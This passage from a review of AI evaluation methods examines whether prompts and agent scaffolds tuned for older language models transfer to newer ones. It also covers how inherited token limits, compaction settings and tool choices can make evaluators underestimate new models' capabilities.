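Adapting an old prompt to a new model is called prompt migration. Davari and colleagues took prompts tuned for GPT-3.5 Turbo on five tasks and moved them to GPT-4o. They then ran 15 rounds of an existing optimizer, PromptAgent, starting either from the old prompt or from a plain one. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy in percent, averaged over five random seeds.

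| Task | Plain prompt, untuned | Old prompt, untuned | Tuned from plain prompt | Tuned from old prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal judgment | 71.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 73.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 54.8 | 58.2 | 79.0 | 75.1 |
| Questions about a table of penguins | 92.9 | 95.8 | 95.2 | 92.3 |
| Similarity of biomedical sentences | 69.9 | 72.2 | 76.7 | 76.1 |
| Whether one statement implies another | 79.3 | 80.3 | 80.0 | 78.7 |

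Before tuning, the old prompt was ahead on every task, by 2.4 points on average. After tuning, the searches that started from it were ahead on only one task and behind by 1.7 points on average. Of the five differences after tuning, only the losses on the shape and penguin tasks were statistically significant. This is direct evidence of negative transfer, since both searches ran for the same number of rounds on the same model.

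On three of the tasks, the untuned old prompt beat both tuned prompts. One likely reason is that the optimizer had only 30 to 100 validation questions per task, so it could easily select a worse prompt by chance. An evaluator should therefore test the old prompt again at the end, alongside the tuned prompts.

Davari and colleagues blame what they call instruction loss. PromptAgent learns only from mistakes, so while fixing one error it may delete an instruction that was helping with other questions. Their own method, TRAS, makes two changes:

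- It also looks at questions the model answered correctly, identifies the parts of the prompt that seem to have helped, and tells the optimizer to keep them.
- It collects several critiques of the same prompt and merges them, so that one bad critique has less influence.

TRAS protects the useful parts of an old prompt starting in the first round. It waits three or four rounds if it starts from a plain prompt, because protecting a weak prompt too early holds back the search.

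TRAS, starting from the old prompts, averaged 86.9% on GPT-4o, compared with 79.2% for PromptAgent, and used 4–6% fewer calls. The researchers did not report results for TRAS starting from a plain prompt on GPT-4o, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the old prompts. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, TRAS did start from a plain prompt, and it beat PromptAgent by an average of 6.5 points. That is nearly as large as the 7.7-point gain on GPT-4o, so most of the improvement may have come from a better optimizer. The test sets were also small, with 40 questions for the biomedical task.

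### Successive versions and unrelated models

None of these studies tried the same prompts on both a model's direct successor and an unrelated model, so they don't show whether prompts work better on the successor, as one might expect.

| Study | Prompts tuned on | Moved to | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davari and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Same developer, but not the next release |
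| *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Newer version in the same family |
| Shi and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 | Unrelated |
| Lesort and colleagues | Seven models | Eight models | Mostly unrelated |

Some indirect evidence supports reusing prompts between closely related models. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rely on the same parts of a prompt. They gave 11 models a passage and a true-or-false question, removed one sentence at a time, and recorded how much each model's preference for "true" over "false" changed. For each pair of models, they then calculated how much of the variation in one model's changes the other model's changes could explain. The median was 45%. The highest figure, 83%, was for Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B, two versions of the same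 size.

These were ordinary questions rather than tuned prompts, and Llama 3.3 was a fairly modest update, but the results suggest that an evaluator can trust an old prompt more after a small update than after a switch to a very different model. They also show that similar scores don't establish that two models use a prompt in the same way, because on this benchmark every pair of models agreed less about which sentences mattered than about the answers.

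Vera Zúñiga (2026) reports in *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* that researchers have called the failure of tuned prompts to carry over to another model "model drifting". The paper also cites earlier findings that the best prompt templates may not transfer even between models in the same family.

### Which parts of a prompt carry over

These results may be mixed because tuned prompts contain two kinds of text. One is facts about the task, such as the list of permitted answers, which should help any model that lacks them. The other is corrections for one model's habits, such as a repeated warning about a formatting mistake, which may not help a model that never makes that mistake and may distract it.

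The prompts that Davari and colleagues tuned for GPT-3.5 Turbo contain some clear task facts. For example, their prompt for geometric shapes lists the 12 possible answers, which the plain prompt leaves out. But some prompts contain what look like leftovers from practice questions. The penguin prompt includes a table with three penguins, although the sample question in the paper has four. The prompt for comparing biomedical sentences includes an instruction to consider particular molecules, which will be irrelevant to many pairs of sentences.

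Removing such details may make a prompt more portable. When GRACE stops making progress, it shortens the prompt and replaces specific instructions with more general ones. Shi and colleagues found that GRACE's prompts kept 35–43% of their original gain on the two other models, while prompts from PromptAgent, which has no such step, kept only 18–20%. The two optimizers differ in other ways, so the shortening may not fully explain the difference.

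The chess results fit the same explanation. Jev 1.13 chooses from a list of legal moves, so it can't make formatting mistakes or illegal moves, and its prompt didn't need to correct them. This may be why the prompt helped every other model. By contrast, the best prompts for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite were 78% worked examples, and the prompt taken from that model transferred badly. But these are only two of the seven prompts, and Lesort and colleagues did not test the parts of the prompts separately.

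*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The study started with a prompt containing a worked example of how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. For each of six models, the researchers deleted as much of the example as they could without changing the model's output, removing 65% of the characters on average. Labels and the wording of individual requirements tended to remain, while explanations of how one request related to the next were deleted most often.

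They then tried each shortened prompt on the other five models. With the randomness setting at zero, 22 of the 30 combinations gave usable output, and those 22 reproduced the expected formulas with an average accuracy of 78%. The shortest prompt, at about 29 tokens, averaged about 49% on other models, while one of about 90 tokens averaged 97%. A new model may need text that the old one could do without, so an evaluator who wants to shorten an inherited prompt should do it on the new model rather than the old one. However, the experiment covered one narrow task with only two test cases, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

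It may also be impossible to sort text neatly into parts that transfer between models and parts that don't. Vera Zúñiga placed the same nine-token fragment before the input to six small models and measured how often they repeated themselves endlessly when generating the most likely token at each step. The fragment increased repetition in two models and reduced it in four. Several explanations of the direction based on the text alone or the model alone failed when tested on more texts or models. Measuring repetition is very different from measuring how well a model answers questions, but the result suggests that the same words can have opposite effects on different models even when there is no task to misunderstand.

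The distinction between task facts and corrections is therefore a reasonable guess, but none of these studies labelled the lines of a tuned prompt and measured the effect of each kind on a new model. An evaluator can run a version of that test by deleting one sentence at a time, as Chlenski and colleagues did. A prompt with 20 sentences would need 21 runs, or about two weeks at Sengupta and Wang's fastest pace. Deleting whole paragraphs or using a small share of the tasks would take less time. Deleting single sentences can also miss the effect of an instruction that is stated twice, because removing one statement has no effect while the other remains.

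## Reusing agent scaffolds that were built for an earlier model

A scaffold takes much longer to build than a prompt, so evaluators have more reason to keep an old one. A scaffold also restricts the model in more ways, because it sets which actions the model can take, what it remembers and when it has to stop and plan. METR built a scaffold called Triframe for OpenAI's o1-preview and was still using it to test GPT-5.

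### METR's old scaffolds against the developers' new ones

METR uses two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, for most of its time-horizon measurements. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several others each propose an action, and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated one.

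METR hasn't tuned either scaffold for a particular family of models, but Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into their own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. METR's scaffolds could therefore be limiting newer models' performance. In February 2026 METR checked this by running Claude Opus 4.5 in both ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in both Triframe and Codex.

METR found no significant difference between the scaffolds for either model. It resampled the results many times and counted how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which leans towards the older scaffold. Earlier tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max hadn't shown major improvements from the newer scaffolds either.

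The token limit probably doesn't explain the result. Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code still seemed to be rising near the limit of 8 million tokens, but when METR repeated the test with 32 million, the time horizon barely changed.

A likelier reason is that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering more help, though there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

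New scaffolds are also at a disadvantage because nobody has debugged them on the evaluator's tasks. METR rescored some runs after finding that its scoring code had rejected correct answers because of stray spaces and line breaks. It described its versions of the two coding agents as still rough and thought that small changes might bring moderate gains.

These results support keeping a general scaffold for several releases. But METR compared its scaffolds with only two ready-made ones and didn't search for the best scaffold for either model. The choice between METR's own two scaffolds may also matter, since in preliminary tests Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. If those results hold up, an evaluator who had kept only one scaffold would have underestimated one of the models.

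Developers' scaffolds are harder to keep constant. OpenAI updated Codex when it released GPT-6 Astra, so an evaluator who switches to both changes the model and the scaffold at once.

The scaffold can affect which model answers. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that flag some prompts. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the API refused flagged prompts by default, while Claude Code passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8, and noted the switch in a separate log entry. An evaluator using Claude Code would therefore get a mixture of two models' answers and have to search the logs to separate them.

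### Moving ten tuned scaffolds to two new models

People wrote METR's scaffolds for general use, but a program can also tune a scaffold to one model's failures. A scaffold fitted so closely to one model may transfer less well to others. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. Most such programs work like the prompt optimizers described earlier, but they also change the scaffold's tools and control code. A second model, called the optimizer, reads the failed runs and makes the edits. After several rounds, the program returns the version with the best validation score.

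VERSE also lets the optimizer try out an edit before submitting it. In the full version, the optimizer can also rewrite its own tools and notes between rounds.

The researchers took ten scaffolds, each from a different version of this search. Eight came from four published methods, each run with and without VERSE's testing tools, and two came from optimizers that could rewrite their own tools. The searches had tuned all ten for the same small, unnamed model on SWE-rebench, a collection of real software problems from GitHub. The researchers then tested the scaffolds with two other models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and DeepSeek V3.2, on 108 problems that the searches had not used.

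DeepSeek V3.2 solved an average of 26.5% of the problems with the ten scaffolds unchanged, compared with 28.1% with the plain scaffold that every search had started from. Only two of the ten did better than the plain one.

The researchers then ran two more rounds of search on each new model, starting from each of the ten scaffolds. For comparison, they also restarted two of the methods from the plain scaffold. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after the second round.

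| Scaffold | Qwen3-Coder-480B | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain scaffold, no tuning | 13.9 | 28.1 |
| Best of ten warm starts | 22.8 | 33.0 |
| Best of two cold starts | 17.9 | 24.4 |
| Average of ten warm starts | 17.4 | 26.6 |
| Average of two cold starts | 15.3 | 23.8 |

Wang and colleagues point out that the best warm start beat the best cold start on both models, and suggest that tuning a scaffold once and then adapting it for a round or two can be a practical way to move to a new model. But this comparison picks the winners by their test scores, and ten warm starts have more chances than two cold starts to get a high score by luck. Comparing averages is fairer, and on average the warm starts lead by only about two or three points.

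Two of the methods ran from both starting points, which allows a closer comparison. The warm start scored higher in three of the four pairs, by 1.9 to 6.2 points, and lower in the fourth, by 2.5. The fourth pair looks like negative transfer, but each search ran only once, and when the researchers repeated searches on the original small model, the same method gave scores up to 4.3 points apart.

The DeepSeek V3.2 results also show that tuning can produce a scaffold that does worse than the plain one. Both cold starts ended below the plain scaffold they had started from, and so did eight of the ten warm starts. The two exceptions came from HarnessX, one of the four published methods, with and without VERSE's tools. An evaluator should therefore test the plain scaffold again at the end, just as with an old prompt.

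The cold starts reset the agent's scaffold to the plain version, but the optimizer kept the tools and notes it had written for itself while working on the small model. The cold starts also had only two rounds, while the original searches had six, so a longer search from the plain scaffold might have caught up. Neither new model was a successor to the small one, so the experiment can't show whether scaffolds transfer better between successive releases.

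A warm start could still save a lot of work. In the main VERSE experiments, a six-round search took about 1,000 to 1,500 task runs, where a task run is one attempt by the agent at one task. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) report similar numbers in *AutoSaddler* for GAIA2, a benchmark for general assistants. Their own method used about 1,000 task runs and two competing methods used about 2,800. If two rounds take a third as many runs as six, adapting an old scaffold in two rounds would save roughly 700 to 1,000 task runs for each new model.

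### Which parts of the scaffolds carried over

The scaffold that HarnessX tuned with VERSE's tools gave the largest gain of any scaffold reused unchanged, raising Qwen3-Coder-480B's score from 13.9% to 21.0%. Wang and colleagues compared the model's runs with and without the scaffold to find out why it helped.

With the plain scaffold, the model made all its code changes through the command line, where quotation marks and other special characters can break a command. The inherited scaffold added an editing tool that takes the new text as an ordinary argument, which avoids this problem. It also included reminders for the agent to edit the code and run the tests, and fixes for two common errors in the software environment.

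The model used the editing tool in all 108 runs. It solved eight problems that the earlier attempts had failed, and in all eight, a problem with quotation marks had kept the earlier change from reaching the file.

The scaffold from the full version of VERSE didn't transfer to Qwen3-Coder-480B, which solved 12.7% of the problems with it, slightly fewer than with the plain scaffold. The VERSE scaffold mostly contained corrections for the small model's habits. Wang and colleagues concluded that fixes for tool errors carry over if many models make those errors, but that fixes for one model's habits don't. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests mainly on two scaffolds run on one new model and hasn't been tested as a general rule.

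A second experiment fits the explanation. The researchers tuned another ten scaffolds for the small model on Terminal-Bench, where agents complete tasks at a command line, and moved them to the same two new models. On Qwen3-Coder-480B, the unchanged scaffolds solved an average of 28.1% of the tasks, compared with 30.0% for the plain scaffold. After two more rounds, the best of them reached only 31.1%. The agent here did not have to pass code changes through command-line quoting, so the fix that had helped so much on SWE-rebench could not help it.

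The results on DeepSeek V3.2 were a little better. The best warm start solved 40.4% of the Terminal-Bench tasks after two rounds, and the best cold start solved 35.6%. But the ten warm starts averaged 35.6%, almost the same as the plain scaffold's 35.2%.

Changing the tasks can hurt a scaffold's performance as much as changing the model. When the researchers kept the small model but moved its SWE-rebench scaffolds to Terminal-Bench, all ten did worse than the plain scaffold, by an average of five points. Scaffolds moved from Terminal-Bench to SWE-rebench did about one point better than the plain scaffold on average. This matters to an evaluator who tunes a scaffold on an ordinary coding benchmark and then uses it to test for dangerous capabilities.

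Qiu, Seneviratne and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessNet*, report a more positive result. They tuned scaffolds for groups of cooperating agents on the AgentBench benchmark, then replaced the underlying models. The scaffolds remained effective, which they attribute to rules about the task that hold for any model. SelfSearch, described earlier, also kept some of its gain on a different model. These results show that an old scaffold can still help, but not that it does as well as one tuned for the new model.

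If only some parts of a scaffold carry over to a new model, an evaluator could save the parts separately instead of passing on the whole scaffold. *HARNESS²* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this between tasks. The system starts each task from the same basic scaffold and keeps a library of earlier scaffolds, with notes on when each change worked and the evidence for it. The optimizer takes only what seems useful from the library. A library built on one set of professional tasks improved results on another set. Xu and colleagues didn't design the system for new models, but an evaluator could also use notes on why each part was added to decide what to check after a release.

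### Whether stronger models need less scaffolding

If stronger models needed less scaffolding, old scaffolds would matter less with each release, and an evaluator could eventually use one simple scaffold for everything. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether stronger models do need less.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, EPFL and Apple, 2026) tested scaffolds for machine-learning work. Its main benchmark, MLE-bench, uses past competitions from the website Kaggle and measures how often an agent would have won a medal. Every scaffold ran the same model on the same hardware for up to 24 hours.

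Researchers began with a model that could only write a script and read error messages, then added features one at a time. The largest gain came from letting the model read files and run code itself. Once it could do this, four strategies for choosing which earlier solution to improve gave similar results. The largest difference between them was 2.7 percentile points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 6.6.

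Next they removed the outer search and gave the model one long session to use as it liked. This won medals significantly more often than any of the four strategies. Adding more agents brought no significant gain, and three parallel agents that could message one another did much worse, winning medals in 33.3% of attempts compared with 55.7% for one agent alone.

Brilliantov and colleagues also compared the single session with four published scaffolds for the same kind of work. With the strong models, none of the four was significantly better than the single session. With GLM 5.2, the single session won medals in 62.5% of attempts, compared with 47.1% for the best published scaffold. But with the smaller Gemma 4 31B, one elaborate scaffold had a higher average than the single session, though the confidence intervals overlapped. This fits the idea that weaker models benefit more from a fixed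 procedure.

They matched the scaffolds on time but not on tokens. With GLM 5.2, a single session used about $12 of tokens, six times as much as one of the published scaffolds, because each step sends the whole conversation again. Renting the hardware for these tasks cost more than the tokens, but an evaluator with a strict token budget might find the simple approach less attractive.

Starace (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. Starace tested five models on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, using ReAct and two scaffolds that are more structured. One has separate planning, acting and rating roles, and the other writes a full plan before it acts. Before collecting data, Starace registered a prediction that the choice of scaffold would affect the strongest models less.

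The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds. It leaves out runs affected by a software fault that mainly hit two of the Claude models.

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

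The Claude models followed the prediction on the easier questions but not on the harder ones. On the harder questions, Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three, had the largest difference between scaffolds. It answered 84% correctly with its best scaffold and 56% with ReAct. The statistical test rejected the prediction overall.

The 28-point difference for Opus 4.7 falls to 14 points if the failed runs count as wrong answers. ReAct also lacked the text editor that the other two scaffolds had, and it used a web browser instead of web search. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with ReAct therefore reflect differences in tools as well as structure. The two structured scaffolds shared the same tools with each other and had nearly equal advantages over ReAct for Opus 4.7, so the tools could account for much of the difference.

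The two studies differ in several other ways:

| | Brilliantov and colleagues | Starace |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Machine-learning projects lasting up to 24 hours | Questions about web pages and files |
| Models | Open-weight | Closed |
| Simple scaffold | One session, with tools chosen by the researchers | A standard ReAct scaffold, used as it came |
| Reasoning mode | Maximum effort in nearly every run | Off |
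| Budget | Same time and hardware | ReAct used the most tokens |

The reasoning setting may matter most. A scaffold that makes a model write a plan gives it a chance to think, which a model with reasoning switched on already has. Part of the effect Starace measured could therefore disappear at the settings evaluators normally use to find the most a model can do. Neither study ran the same scaffolds with reasoning on and off to test this.

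The claims conflict much less when stated precisely. Brilliantov and colleagues found that elaborate structure adds little to a strong model that already has good tools, but the scaffold still mattered in their tests. Access to files and code made a large difference, and letting three parallel agents message one another cut their medal rate from 52.4% to 33.3%. Starace's results for GPT-5.5 also fit the claim that some strong models gain little from extra structure.

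Other evidence supports this. Brilliantov and colleagues cite an analysis by Sghaier and colleagues of 35 releases of software-engineering scaffolds, which found no significant improvement on the SWE-bench benchmark when the model stayed the same. An evaluator who kept a slightly out-of-date scaffold would apparently have lost little performance.

But missing scaffold features can still hide much of what even one of the strongest models can do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* tested whether the model could work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold, which let it carry forward notes of its own choosing, and 99.9% with one that also kept its internal reasoning from one request to the next and shortened long conversations. The second scaffold also cost less to run, at $19,000 instead of $26,000.

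That gap is far larger than normal variation. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, scaffold and run, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

An evaluator who inherits an elaborate scaffold should also test the new model in a plain one. The plain scaffold needs good general tools and any features the developer provides for that model. Otherwise, comparing the two will be a poor test of whether the extra structure helps.

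### Removing parts that a new model no longer needs

Developers who maintain a scaffold through several releases also have to decide which parts to remove. Anthropic describes a scaffold for long programming jobs that it first built around Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached what it seemed to treat as its context limit. Summarizing the conversation didn't solve the problem, so the scaffold periodically cleared the context completely and started a new agent with a file that described the work done and the next steps.

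Anthropic used resets to keep an earlier model from finishing tasks early. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, so Anthropic removed the resets. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) calls them "dead weight" and warns that such leftovers can limit a model's performance. Leftover scaffolding also adds tokens and delay to every run.

The new scaffold had three agents. One turned a short request into a detailed plan, one wrote the program, and one tested it and reported faults. When an Anthropic engineer asked for a tool for making video games, this scaffold cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent running Opus 4.5. But its game was playable, while the single agent's game didn't respond to the controls.

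The engineer then tried to simplify the scaffold, at first by cutting it back drastically and adding some new ideas at the same time. The results got worse, and it was hard to tell which of the missing parts had mattered. The engineer switched to removing one part at a time and looking at what changed.

After Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work, the engineer stopped dividing the job into short stages and had the testing agent check the program once at the end instead of after every stage. The engineer kept the planner because the model built programs with fewer features without it. The testing agent still helped with parts of a program near the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do alone, but was unnecessary for easier parts. So whether a component is worth keeping can depend on the task as well as the model.

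This is one engineer's account of a few projects, judged largely by using the finished programs. The model also changed partway through, so it is hard to separate the effect of Opus 4.6 from that of the simpler scaffold. Anthropic gives clearer figures for a different change. In the older design, the model had to read every result its tools returned. When Anthropic let Opus 4.6 write code to filter those results first, its score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, rose from 45.3% to 61.6%.

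Testing a ten-part scaffold by removing one part at a time takes ten tests, compared with 1,024 for every combination of parts. Like deleting single sentences from a prompt, this method can miss parts that do the same job.

Noise is a bigger problem. Suppose an agent solves 40% of 89 tasks, and an evaluator runs it once with a part and once without. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

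√(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 89) ≈ 0.073

or about 7 percentage points. A part that is really worth 3 points would be invisible. Bringing the standard error down to 1.5 points could take up to 24 runs of each version, or five to ten weeks at Sengupta and Wang's pace. An evaluator will often do better to read the logs and see whether the agent still makes the mistake that a part was there to prevent.

### When a newer model handles an old tool worse

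An old scaffold can also cause new problems. Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, describes a fault in the coding agent Pi. Its editing tool accepts a list of changes, each with the old and new text. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes added extra fields with invented names, such as "requireUnique". Pi then rejected the whole request and prompted the model to retry. Older Claude models didn't add these fields.

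In the requests that Ronacher inspected, the edits themselves were correct. The fault depended heavily on the earlier conversation. A simple request to edit a file never triggered it, but when Ronacher continued one user's long session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning roughly halved the failure rate. Switching on a strict mode, which seems to prevent the model from producing fields that the tool doesn't define, eliminated the failures.

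Ronacher suspects that Anthropic now trains its models in Claude Code or something like it. Claude Code's editing tool has a simpler format with one optional extra field, and it silently ignores fields it doesn't recognize. A model trained there would learn that format and face no penalty for adding a stray field. Anthropic's training is not public, so this is a guess. The OpenAI Codex models Ronacher tested didn't have the problem.

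An evaluator may mistake rejected requests for a lack of ability. Each retry uses some of the token budget, and a scaffold that doesn't allow retries would record a failure. Short tests never triggered the fault, so a quick check that the old tools still work may miss it. Counting the rejected tool requests in full-length runs and comparing the rate with the previous model's would catch it with almost no extra work.

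## How inherited assumptions hide capabilities that are new

When a warm start misses a new capability, the results usually look normal. The old configuration runs without errors, the new model beats its predecessor, and the evaluator has no obvious reason to keep looking. This can happen in at least five ways:

- The search stops varying a setting because it made no difference to the old model.
- The search never tries a configuration on the new model because the old model did badly with it.
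- The list of options is older than the release and leaves out something new.
- The scaffold prevents the model from doing something it has become able to do.
- The search ends as soon as the new model matches the old best score.

### A setting that made no difference before

The clearest example comes from BrowseComp, a test of web research. A long search can produce more text than the model can process at once. With compaction, the model summarizes its earlier work and continues from the summary. The compaction budget limits how far it can continue this way.

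Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% whatever its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same setup. Anthropic attributes this to its models getting better at choosing what to remember. Opus models are also larger than Sonnet models, so size may account for part of the gap between them.

Suppose an evaluator had tuned a scaffold on Sonnet 4.5, found that every compaction budget they tried gave the same score, and then moved on to Opus 4.6. If they had dropped "unimportant" settings from the search, a strategy that often failed for Stoll and colleagues, they would have fixed the compaction budget immediately. They would sensibly have picked the cheapest value.

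A Gaussian process nearly ignores the budget setting even if nobody decides to drop it. Its kernel is fitted to scores that don't change with the budget, so the fitted correlation between the smallest and largest budgets is close to 1. Suppose the correlation is 0.99, the prior has a mean of 43% and a standard deviation of 10 points, and Opus 4.6 scores 60% with the smallest budget (an invented figure). For the largest budget, the surrogate then predicts 43 + 0.99 × (60 − 43) = 59.8%, with a standard deviation of 10 × √(1 − 0.99²) = 1.4 points. The true score of 84% would be 17 standard deviations above the prediction. Whatever the value of κ, the search would try any untested prompt with a similar predicted score and a standard deviation of 10 points before it tried the largest budget.

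The evaluator would see a rise from 43% to 60% and might well be pleased with it. An earlier test had found that a larger compaction budget had no effect, and that finding was correct, but only for Sonnet 4.5. If a colleague asked whether a larger budget could help now, the records would seem to rule it out.

Perrone and colleagues' boxes might have worked better. When a setting makes no difference, the value that comes out best in each old search is random, so a box drawn around the best values from several searches would probably stay wide. The box would narrow if evaluators always broke ties by choosing the value that uses the least compute.

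### How token limits came to hide successes

Evaluators once had good reasons to stop varying the token budget too. METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that every model did better with more tokens, but that most levelled off far below their token limits. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a similar pattern in hacking tests. Until recently, a larger budget mostly added cost without improving results, because models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes.

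This began to change with models released around November 2025. AISI and the security company Irregular gave older and newer models much larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Both used some form of compaction. The older models improved, but the newer ones improved more and made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved at 50 million tokens but not at 10 million.

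Since the older models also improved, poor scaffolds may have caused some of the earlier plateaus. AISI says it can't precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, though it did compare models in the same type of scaffold.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes the effect using an 80% time horizon for short, self-contained hacking tasks. This is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time.

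| | Horizon at 2.5 million tokens | Horizon at 50 million tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recent model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours | 6 times |
| The best current models | About 2 hours | About 14 hours | 7 times |

An evaluator who inherited the smaller limit would have greatly understated both. The gap between the two rows grows from 1 hour 20 minutes to 10 hours, although the ratio only rises from 3 to 3.5. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours. Still, the trend for the best models of the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If horizons doubled every five months at 2.5 million tokens, they would double about every three months at 50 million.

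A fixed token limit hides success on the hardest tasks first. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a person would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. Its test The Last Ones simulates an attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who inherited a limit of 10 million would have recorded no completions for any model, and a long run of zeros looks like strong evidence that models can't complete the attack. Counting how many of the attack's 32 steps each model completed would at least show progress.

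Testing a slightly larger budget can make the old budget look sufficient when it isn't. AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points to the success rate. If each doubling adds 3 points, raising the budget from 2.5 to 5 million tokens gains too little to detect by comparing single runs on 89 tasks, where the standard error was about 7 points. Raising it from 2.5 to 50 million is 4.3 doublings, which would add about 13 points.

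The most economical budget can also change with the model. Irregular proposes choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose an old model succeeds in 5 of 100 attempts at any budget. Each success costs $40 at $2 an attempt and $200 at $10 an attempt, so an evaluator would choose the $2 budget. If a new model succeeds in 5 of 100 attempts at $2 but 30 of 100 at $10, the larger budget lowers the cost per success from $40 to $33. An evaluator who kept the $2 budget would measure a success rate of 5% instead of 30%.

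Evaluators sometimes keep a low token limit on purpose. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple scaffold so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The limit is a sensible choice for tracking a trend, but AISI says it understates what the models can do, and later readers could mistake the measured time horizon for a maximum.

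### Configurations that the old model handled badly

In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, one bad score on the old model could keep a configuration out of the search for a very long time. The evaluator would see a low predicted score for that configuration and might mistake the prediction for a measurement.

Assumptions inherited from weaker models are likely to hide the benefit of tools. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) compares how well 28 models propose research ideas with and without tools. On average, tools raised the quality score by a modest 0.34, and they helped only 19 of the 28 models. The effect depended heavily on how strong the model was, ranging from a loss of 0.18 for the weakest quarter to a gain of 0.76 for the strongest. An evaluator who had tested only weak models would have concluded that tools do harm, which was true of those models but not of the strongest ones.

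Anthropic saw something similar with agents that play Pokémon and keep notes in files. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had got no further than the second town, and two of its 31 files held almost the same facts about caterpillar Pokémon. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had won three gym badges and had ten files, including a list of lessons from its own failures. Someone who had read only Sonnet 3.5's notes might have wanted to remove the note-taking tool.

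An approach that suited old models can also hold back new ones. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared one long attempt with ten shorter attempts that shared the same total budget. Ten attempts did better on average on all five benchmarks, but the advantage was smaller for newer models. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all solved fewer problems with ten short attempts than with one long one. The sample was only 12 problems, so this could partly be noise.

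If a model needs one long attempt to solve a task, an evaluator who always splits a ten-million-token budget into ten equal attempts would see it fail ten times. Ten failures seem more convincing than one, but each attempt would have had only a million tokens.

### Options that the old search never had

A search that reuses an earlier model's list of settings can't test settings that aren't on it. With earlier Opus models, developers had to set a fixed number of tokens for reasoning. Opus 4.6 can decide for itself how much to reason, guided by a setting with four levels of effort, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article. An inherited list would include several token amounts but no effort levels. The search could test every combination on the list at the default effort, and its records would look complete even though the other effort levels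 were never tested.

Careful evaluators inherit test settings too. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per model call on all five of their main benchmarks because accuracy on one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, reportedly peaked at that amount. This was a reasonable choice, but accuracy could peak at a different amount on hacking or programming tasks, or with a later model.

This kind of omission is probably the easiest to fix, because developers announce new options. It is harder to notice that a new model has become better at using an existing option. For example, compaction budgets were already adjustable with Sonnet 4.5, and no release note would have prompted an evaluator to try them again.

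### Scaffolds that block a new ability

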